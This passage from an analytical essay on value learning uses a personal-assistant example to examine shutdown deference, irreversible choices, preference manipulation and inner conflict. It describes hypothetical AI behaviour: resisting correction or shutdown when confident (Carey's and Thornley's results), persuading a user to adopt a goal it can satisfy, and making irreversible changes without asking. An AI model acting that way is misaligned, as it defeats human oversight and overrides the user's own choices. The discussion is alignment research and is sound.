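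That reply requires the assistant's conclusions to be correct. *The Veto Variable* also reports Ryan Carey's finding that a robot with the wrong prior beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game. This is a serious concern for the PreDCA weights, because they depend on a programming language, a reference distribution and a list of candidates. If Ruth's real goal isn't on the list, further evidence can make the assistant more confident in a wrong one. Her refusal might then be the only sign of the mistake, and the assistant would dismiss it as her error.

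Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that deliberately keeping the assistant permanently unsure can make it less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced what it achieved, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

Others would make deference a separate requirement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes systems that defer on certain decisions even when they believe they understand what is right better than people do. Benavoli and colleagues propose building this into the way the assistant scores its options. The assistant first compares options by whether they comply with an instruction to shut down, and considers its task only if they tie. A fixed bonus for compliance wouldn't be enough, because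 a long enough series of tasks could outweigh it.

The objection doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule doesn't depend on anything the assistant has yet to learn. But it gives up the original attraction of assistance games, in which the assistant deferred because it wanted to help. It can also require too much deference. *ARCHES* gives the example of a system that runs a city's electricity grid, where letting one person shut it down could kill many people. A rule that protects only Ruth's power to stop her own assistant would carry much less risk.

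A middle course is to count Ruth's wish to decide for herself as something she values under every candidate goal. Overruling her then does some harm under each goal, even when the assistant can predict her refusal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. One condition is that the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it interfered with the shutdown button. An assistant that cares about respecting Ruth's decisions doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But if the harm of overruling her is finite, a large enough expected benefit can still outweigh it.

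### Choices that the assistant cannot undo

The value of a later answer depends on whether the assistant can still act on it. Suppose the scores apply in each of two weeks, and Ruth will reveal her goal after the first week. If the assistant can reverse everything it does, it gains nothing by waiting. It should do X now and switch if necessary, for an expected total of 5.45 + 8.45 = 13.9.

Now suppose X and Y are permanent but Z isn't. Choosing X in the first week gives 5.45 in both weeks, or 10.9 in total. Choosing Z first and the best option afterwards gives 4.45 + 8.45 = 12.9. Starting with Z gives up one unit in the first week but leaves the assistant free to choose any option in the second. If she might not answer, Z is still the better first choice as long as the chance of an answer is above one third.

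This caution follows from maximising the expected score over both weeks, without any special rule for risk, provided the assistant plans for what it may learn. But delay can also be irreversible. If X is available only in the first week, starting with Z gives a total of 10.7, and the assistant should do X at once.

Neth discusses a harder case from Stuart Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that is confident people would accept this, and that thinks their answers might be misleading, may go ahead without asking. The option of waiting protects people only if the assistant expects later evidence that could change its decision. Otherwise, it sees no value in delaying a permanent change.

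### Questions and actions that change the goal

Good's theorem assumes that asking doesn't change the person's preferences, but a question can suggest its own answer. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth, "Wouldn't you be happier walking to work?", and the wording makes her say yes half the time under B and C. Her yes then raises A's weight only from 36% to 53%. The question is worth 1.5 units, half as much as a neutral version, even if the assistant knows exactly how leading it is.

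An assistant may also have a reason to change her goal deliberately. Suppose it could persuade her to adopt A. If it scores the outcome by whatever goal she ends up with, persuading her and doing X is worth 10, more than the 8.45 it expects from asking about her present goal. Asking is better if it scores the outcome by her original goal, because X is still worth only 5.45 after she has been persuaded.

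Kosoy's protocol avoids this incentive by inferring the goal from the user as they were before the AI started. What Ruth says later can count only as evidence about her earlier goal, so the assistant would keep serving that goal even if she changed her mind for good reasons.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an agent that learns how its actions affect the values people report. It offers three conditions to stop the agent from benefiting from that influence. The strictest rules out an action if any later rise in those values is attributable to it, while a looser one considers only the action's average effect over time.

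Such a condition would be hard to apply to Ruth because she has never walked to work. A trial week might show that she had wanted to walk all along, or it might give her a new taste for walking. In both cases she would say afterwards that she likes it, so the assistant couldn't tell from her answer alone whether it had discovered her goal or changed it.

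## Whether conflicting candidates show a conflict in the person

If we ask whether a trial week of walking revealed Ruth's goal or changed it, we assume that she had one definite goal beforehand. But goals A and B both have weight, and the hike and the walk are good choices under A but not under B.

A and B may be rival hypotheses about a single goal. If so, Ruth has at most one of them, and the conflict is only in the assistant's beliefs, just as a doctor can be unsure which of two illnesses a patient has.

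Alternatively, she may want both to be active and to rest, and what she does would depend on how she chooses between them. This would be an inner conflict, and it would remain even if the assistant knew everything about her.

There may also be no fact about which goal she has beyond what her behaviour supports. Similarly, some places are clearly on a mountain and others clearly aren't, but no surveyor could find the exact line where the mountain begins.

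The best argument that there is no fact about which goal Ruth has is that the goals' weights depend on choices that don't describe anything in her. Goal A had the most weight under some programming languages and assumptions about competence, while C had the most under others. People also learn many routines by trial and error before they know what the routines are for, so there may be nothing in Ruth's head that corresponds to A rather than B. But it would follow that there is no fact about her goal only if no further evidence could separate the candidates.

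### The case for treating her as one agent

Kosoy defends the single-agent model partly as a matter of method. She starts with the simplest model and goes beyond it only when she understands it well and it is clearly inadequate. She plans to develop the theory, compare it with cognitive science and see where it fails. She doesn't expect philosophical argument alone to settle whether a person contains several agents.

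Kosoy also argues that when people learn their choices are inconsistent, they recognise this as irrational and change what they do, unless the matter is too small to be worth the effort. She concludes that noise or limited time and information explain such behaviour better than what people fundamentally want. If Ruth began walking as soon as someone mentioned that her neighbour goes the same way, taking the bus would look like an oversight, and A would explain everything she did.

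Kosoy suggests that even if people do contain several agents, these may behave as one. Agents that reason alike can cooperate without communicating, because each can work out that the others will decide as it does. This is called superrationality. She applies the idea both to agents that coexist in one mind and to the same person at different times. Ruth could keep to her plan to hike by reasoning on Sunday morning that if she drops it today, she will drop it every Sunday. But people who understand this reasoning still abandon their plans, so it isn't always enough. Kosoy accepts that she may have to extend her framework.

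### Minds with several parts

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series on models of the mind as a group of agents, agrees that many inconsistencies disappear once people notice them. Someone who learns that doing her chores in a different order would save time will usually change the order. But in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* he points out that people sometimes see that their behaviour makes no sense and carry on anyway, which is the evidence hardest to reconcile with Kosoy's argument.

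Sotala explains conflict within a person as a disagreement between subagents, parts of the mind with different goals. One subagent plans ahead. Others, called protectors, try to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly wrong, and they can overrule the planner. His example is Eric, who grew up in a home where disagreeing with people was unsafe and developed a protector that makes him say yes to everyone. As an adult he takes on too much, so he develops a second protector that avoids people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Each step makes sense as a way to avoid a particular danger, but together they leave him badly off.

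Habits fit the same account. Sotala describes a theory in which brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, which help select actions, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals. A person can sincerely think she should stop checking her phone while the system behind the habit keeps outbidding the one that plans. On this view, Ruth might agree that she ought to walk and still board the bus on Monday.

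Economists have built formal models along these lines. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's planner-doer model of 1981, a far-sighted planner tries to control a series of doers who each care only about the present. The planner can change the doers' incentives or remove some of their options. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model of 2006, a long-run self can influence short-run selves but loses utility by doing so. Fudenberg and Levine show that the outcome is the same as if a single person made all the decisions and lost utility by exercising self-control, which supports Kosoy's suggestion that several agents can amount to one.

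It is also unclear how closely the parts resemble agents. Sotala allows that they may be passive sets of beliefs that one system uses at different times. Critics of subagent models think it is enough to say that the brain can start several incompatible actions at once, and they worry that people who believe in inner agents will treat part of themselves as an enemy. The difference matters for an assistant because it has no obligation to satisfy a conditioned reflex. If Ruth takes the bus only because cold air makes her head for the bus stop, she has a habit to overcome, but if she values the chance to rest, the assistant should take that into account.

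### What her choices can show

Suppose Ruth's answers about the hike and the walk could vary from week to week. In the table, 10 means she goes on the hike and takes the bus, and 01 means she stays home on Sunday and walks to work.

| How Ruth chooses | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues A, with an independent 10% chance of a slip in each choice | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Pursues A in 90% of weeks and B in the rest | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
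| Pursues A in half of the weeks and B in the rest | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always settles the hike by A and the walk by B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pursues C without slips | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In each of the first two rows, Ruth hikes in 90% of weeks and walks in 90% of weeks, so an assistant that counted hikes and walks separately would see no difference. But someone who switches between A and B changes both answers together, whereas independent slips produce a mixed answer in 18% of weeks. If Ruth only slipped, the chance of 24 weeks in a row without a mixed answer would be below 1%.

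A person may both switch between goals and slip. If Ruth pursued each goal half the time, with a 10% chance of a slip in each choice, 11 and 00 would each occur in 41% of weeks. Her two answers would match each other in 82% of weeks, as often as if she pursued only A with the same chance of slipping. But if she pursued only A, 00 would occur in only 1% of weeks, so the assistant would need to compare how often each of the four patterns occurs.

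If answers change together, we can conclude only that they have a common cause. Ruth might want only A and be ill one week in ten. Her other choices can help distinguish illness from a desire for B, since B also favours bringing lunch and working the shift, both of which illness would probably disrupt. If her quiet weeks follow the pattern 1100, her choices match B exactly.

None of this helps with Ruth's actual record, which is 1110 every week. It fits A with one standing mistake, B with one standing mistake, C pursued perfectly, or a settled compromise between A and B. If we extended the PreDCA rule to pairs of goals, it would give C four times as much support as the compromise, only because C takes four bits to describe and the compromise takes six. Those six are five bits to describe A and B, and one to specify which goal settles which choice.

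Economists who study choice also ask when to add a second goal. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows what someone would choose from every possible set of options. The observer would probably look first for a single ranking that explains all the choices. No such ranking exists if removing an option the person didn't choose changes her choice. This happened when the Borda rule was used to combine Ruth's candidate goals, since Z won when all four options were available and Y won once W was removed. If Ruth chose that way herself, no single goal could explain her choices.

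Two rankings could explain the choices, one with Z at the top and one with Y. Kalai and colleagues count a set of rankings as an explanation if every choice is the best available under at least one of them. Enough rankings can explain any choices. For four options, four rankings are always enough, each with a different option at the top. The useful measure is therefore the smallest number of rankings that explains the choices, and Kalai and colleagues derive its maximum. Several goals are a convincing explanation only when a few of them account for many choices.

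### Why a steady compromise looks like one goal

The compromise between A and B resembles C for a general reason. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members each maximise expected utility. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists a person deciding for her future selves as one case where the theorem might apply.

The theorem assumes that the group's own preferences can also be represented by a utility function, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that

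U_group = c₀ + c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ + …

for some fixed numbers c. If the group also never ranks a gamble lower when all its members consider it at least as good, we can choose these numbers so that none of the members' multipliers is negative.

In his proof, Hänni supposes that the group's scores contain something that can't be built from the members' scores. Shifting a little probability between outcomes could then change the group's expected score without changing any member's, which the theorem rules out.

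We can see this in Ruth's case by counting matches on the two disputed choices.

| Answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A and B are both indifferent between 10 and 01, but C is not, so no weighted sum of A and B can produce C. The best answer is 11 with more weight on A and 00 with more weight on B, and all four answers tie with equal weights. If Ruth were compromising between A and B, she would choose 10 only to break the tie, and she would switch to 01 for a tiny reward. If she had goal C, she would give something up to avoid switching.

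The difference disappears if each goal has more at stake in a different choice. Suppose the hike is worth two points under A and one under B, while the walk is worth one under A and two under B. With equal weights, the four answers average 1.5, 2, 1 and 1.5 points. Each average is one plus half of C's score. The compromise therefore produces the same preferences as C over the hike and the walk, and no reward or gamble confined to those two choices could distinguish them.

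This helps the single-agent model, because an assistant that found the combined goal could serve Ruth without knowing its parts. But describing her successfully with one utility function wouldn't show that she had only one goal. Hänni makes the same point about expected utility theory in general. A utility function summarises an agent's choices but doesn't describe how the agent works inside.

The theorem doesn't apply if the weights change with Ruth's mood, or if she cares about fairness between her goals. She might prefer tossing a coin between an active week and a restful one to having either for certain. No utility function over the two outcomes can represent this preference, because a gamble's expected score always lies between the scores of its outcomes. Hänni also suspects that a mind can have preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its subagents. For example, Ruth might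 want to keep her promises to the walking club for reasons unrelated to exercise or rest.

### Refusing to swap in either direction

A person with two goals may also have no settled preference between some options. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) describes someone who keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni and keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom. She isn't indifferent, since an indifferent person would swap if it cost nothing. One can model her as a committee of two members, each with a veto, where one cares only about mushrooms and the other only about pepperoni.

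Ruth would behave like this if A and B each had a veto. X scores 10 under A and 0 under B, while Z scores 4 under both. If she had X, A would block a move to Z, and if she had Z, B would block a move to X. To test whether she is just indifferent between X and Z, the assistant could offer her a slightly better version of Z in exchange for X. An indifferent person would accept, but Ruth would refuse if A had a veto. If she gladly exchanged Z for the better version, a general dislike of change couldn't explain her refusal.

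Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. He takes this as theoretical support for the idea that people consist of negotiating subagents. If an AI could read a person's preferences from a complete map of her brain, he would bet that it would find several optimisers rather than one.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author withdrew part of the argument. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each agrees in advance to give up his veto with a certain probability, they can choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before and with pepperoni more often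 in place of mushroom, which both prefer.

As long as the committee's preferences have gaps of this kind, its members can gain from another such agreement. Once they have made all the agreements they can, the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. This is a second possible mechanism for Kosoy's suggestion, in which inner agents become one by making agreements.

The deals require members who expect roughly the same offers and can keep their promises, and a person's parts may not meet these conditions. Sotala quotes a story from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* about trying to work while bored and sleepy. Minsky kept himself going by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem, though the rival had never been interested in it. Minsky thinks such tricks are necessary because a mind that could switch off sleep, hunger or pain would soon die. If one part of the mind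 can influence another only indirectly, inner conflicts can last for years even when every part would gain from a deal.

### Evidence beyond her ordinary choices

Changing the stakes can reveal some mistakes. If Ruth learned that walking mattered much more for her fitness than she had thought, and started walking the next day, she probably never valued the bus much. But a compromise with fixed weights would also switch to walking if the stakes were high enough. In the example with unequal stakes, it switches once the walk is worth more than two points under A, and a single goal with the same scores would switch at the same point.

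If an arrangement kept the shares fair, B would get Sunday in return when A gained the walk, and Ruth's answers would change from 10 to 01. A weighted sum treats the two choices separately, so raising the stakes of walking would not change her decision about the hike. But tired legs would also explain why someone who had started walking to work gave up hiking, so a reliable test needs two choices that don't compete for the same energy, time or money.

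Self-binding, or removing one's own options, is better evidence of a conflict in the person. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* describes Maud, who sets her alarm for six at bedtime and repeatedly hits the snooze button in the morning. A person with one consistent goal who never made mistakes would gain nothing from self-binding. If Maud pays to have the snooze button disabled, she expects to act against her present goal.

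Putting her alarm clock across the room doesn't show that a person's morning behaviour serves a goal, since someone with one goal and a bad habit would do the same. The assistant should look at what she does when the alarm rings. If she gets up, a habit may have been the only obstacle. If she gets out of bed, takes out the batteries and goes back to sleep, part of her is pursuing sleep with some skill. The assistant could measure this by scoring her competence separately for mornings and evenings.

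In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, Schrage (2026) proposes AI systems that gather this kind of evidence. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on self-management and models a person as several strategic players, present and future, who share a body but don't always want the same thing. In his design, the devices people use to commit themselves also produce the data for judging how well those devices work.

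Ruth could also tell the assistant that part of her wants to stay at home. In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo (2014) argues that if people have somewhat different beliefs and desires in different situations, they can rationally do what they think is best for "part of me" while acting against what they think is best for "me". On this account, staying at home needn't be an error of reasoning.

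"I'm torn" can also mean "I don't know". Ruth may want only to feel well by Monday and be unsure whether hiking or resting would achieve that. If she stopped feeling torn once she had the facts, she was uncertain about how to reach a single goal. If she still felt torn when she knew exactly how hiking and resting would each turn out, inner conflict is the better explanation.

Finally, the assistant could ask whether she wants to be rid of her wish to rest. If she does, the wish is closer to a weakness than to a goal. If she stands by both wishes, she has two goals. If her answer changes with the wording of the question, there may be no fact about whether the wish is a goal. This is probably the best single test, but her reflective view isn't independent of the conflict, since Sotala's protectors could influence it and it may depend on when she is asked. *Akrasia as a collective action problem*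 reverses the usual sympathies by calling the Maud who sets the alarm a bully and the Maud who wants to sleep her victim.

Later endorsement can be unstable too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then think the book a failure and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. An assistant told to do whatever she would later endorse could not succeed, because she would regret either choice.

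### What follows for the assistant

The three interpretations lead to different decisions. Suppose the assistant has excluded C, leaving A with a weight of 2/3 and B with 1/3, and must choose among the same four options as before.

| Option | A | B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If A and B are rival hypotheses, the weights may be probabilities, and the expected-value rule selects X. The assistant also has a reason to ask Ruth which goal is hers, because a perfectly reliable answer would raise the expected score to 8.

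If she has both goals, X fully satisfies one and does nothing for the other. Bargaining from W still selects Z if lotteries aren't allowed. Asking her which goal is really hers no longer makes sense, because her answer would show only which wish was stronger at that moment. If the assistant then did something irreversible, it would let a temporary mood permanently decide between her goals.

The weights also no longer show how much each goal should count, since a shorter description doesn't justify giving a goal a larger share of Ruth's life. How often she acts on each goal is no better a guide. If she rests in one week out of ten, that may be because rest matters little to her, or because she badly wants to rest but rarely manages to.

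If there is no fact about Ruth's goal, the assistant can still exclude W and Y, since Z is at least as good as either of them under both A and B and better under at least one. It may choose X or Z, and no calculation from the weights can show that either choice is wrong. But it has to remember its earlier choices, because two exchanges that are each permissible can together leave Ruth worse off under both goals than when she started. For example, it may exchange Z for X because X is better under A, and then exchange X for a poor version of Z that scores 3.5 under both goals because that version is better than X under B.

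When the assistant doesn't know which interpretation is correct, Z is a reasonable choice. Z is fair if she has two goals, and permissible if there is no fact about which goal she has. It is a mistake only if A and B are rival hypotheses about a single goal, and then it loses 2.7 points on average.

### A welfare criterion based on choices alone

Economists have a method for judging policies in such cases without deciding what people's goals are. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say roughly that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, this relation contains no cycles, and no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents it as an advantage that the method doesn't depend on claims about underlying objectives,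 because those claims may be impossible to verify.

Suppose Ruth switched between 11 and 00. The criterion would rank neither above the other, so both would be acceptable. It would rank both above 10, which she never chose, even though 10 splits the disputed choices evenly between A and B. A method based only on choices can't recommend a compromise the person has never tried.

Her actual record gives a more definite result. She always chooses 1110, so the criterion ranks it above the other 15 policies, and an assistant following the criterion would copy her even if the bus is a mistake. The criterion doesn't rank X, Y or Z because she has never had those options. Bernheim and Rangel say that the criterion allows principled refinements, and one could leave out choices that Ruth made under a misunderstanding. But then someone has to decide which choices those are, and the assistant is again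 making claims about her goals.

### Past and future selves

Goals can also conflict because a person changes. Pettigrew wrote his book while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that he would have less time for friends, which he would dislike given his present values, and that becoming a parent might change those values. Should he decide by his present values or by the ones he might acquire?

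He proposes using a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, and devotes the second half of the book to the weights. In one example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, but the job would probably teach her to value conformity more. She would then be very slightly more content as a police officer than she would be as a conservation officer with her present values.

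Suppose conservation work scores 7 by her present values and police work scores 3, but police work scores 7.5 by the values she would acquire in the police. If each choice is judged only by the values she will have when she lives with it, she should join the police. But if her present values have weight w, police work has a weighted average score of 3w + 7.5(1 − w), which exceeds 7 only when w is below 1/9. She should therefore choose conservation unless her present values count for very little.

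For Ruth, this approach gives weight to the person she might become after a year of walking. Unlike Kosoy's protocol, it would respond to later changes of mind, but it would also bring back the incentive to change her, because an assistant could raise her average by making her future self easy to satisfy. Similarly, if police training made Aneri so easy to please that police work scored 20 by her new values, the average would favour the police even with w at one half. The weighted average also needs a common scale for present and future selves, who may value quite different things.

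### Conflicts that are hers to settle

One could object that the assistant shouldn't resolve Ruth's conflicts for her, even fairly. Deciding how much to exercise and rest is part of living her life. If the assistant always arranged her Sundays by the best bargain between A and B, she might never notice that she had a decision to make.

The objection is weak if A and B are rival hypotheses about Ruth's goal, because the assistant would then be discovering something that was already true. It is stronger if she has both goals, and perhaps strongest if there is no fact about which goal she has, because the assistant's choice could then create that fact. After five years of Z, Ruth would probably have the habits and friends that go with Z, and her behaviour would seem to confirm that the assistant had understood her from the start.

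A fair bargain could also preserve a conflict that a person would otherwise outgrow. Sotala thinks people can return to the memories behind a protector, and that the protector may relax once the danger has passed. If an assistant treated Eric's need to please everyone as a permanent party to the bargain, it would keep giving weight to a fear that began in his childhood home.

Leaving everything to the person isn't neutral either. Schrage says that AI agents have no neutral default. For example, Maud's assistant must either sound the alarm again or let her sleep. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can make a binding promise to give 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His assistant sides with his present self if it helps him sign, and with his future self if it refuses.

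Without taking sides, the assistant can still help Ruth with lunch and the shift, which serve both goals, and keep the disputed choices reversible. It can also show her the pattern in her weeks and offer commitments that expire after a month. It could ask her in advance, at different times of day and in different moods, what to do when her instructions conflict, and change the agreed rule only if she wants the change on most of those occasions. That would keep her mood on any one morning from determining the outcome, but a strong wish that she rarely feels would almost never prevail.
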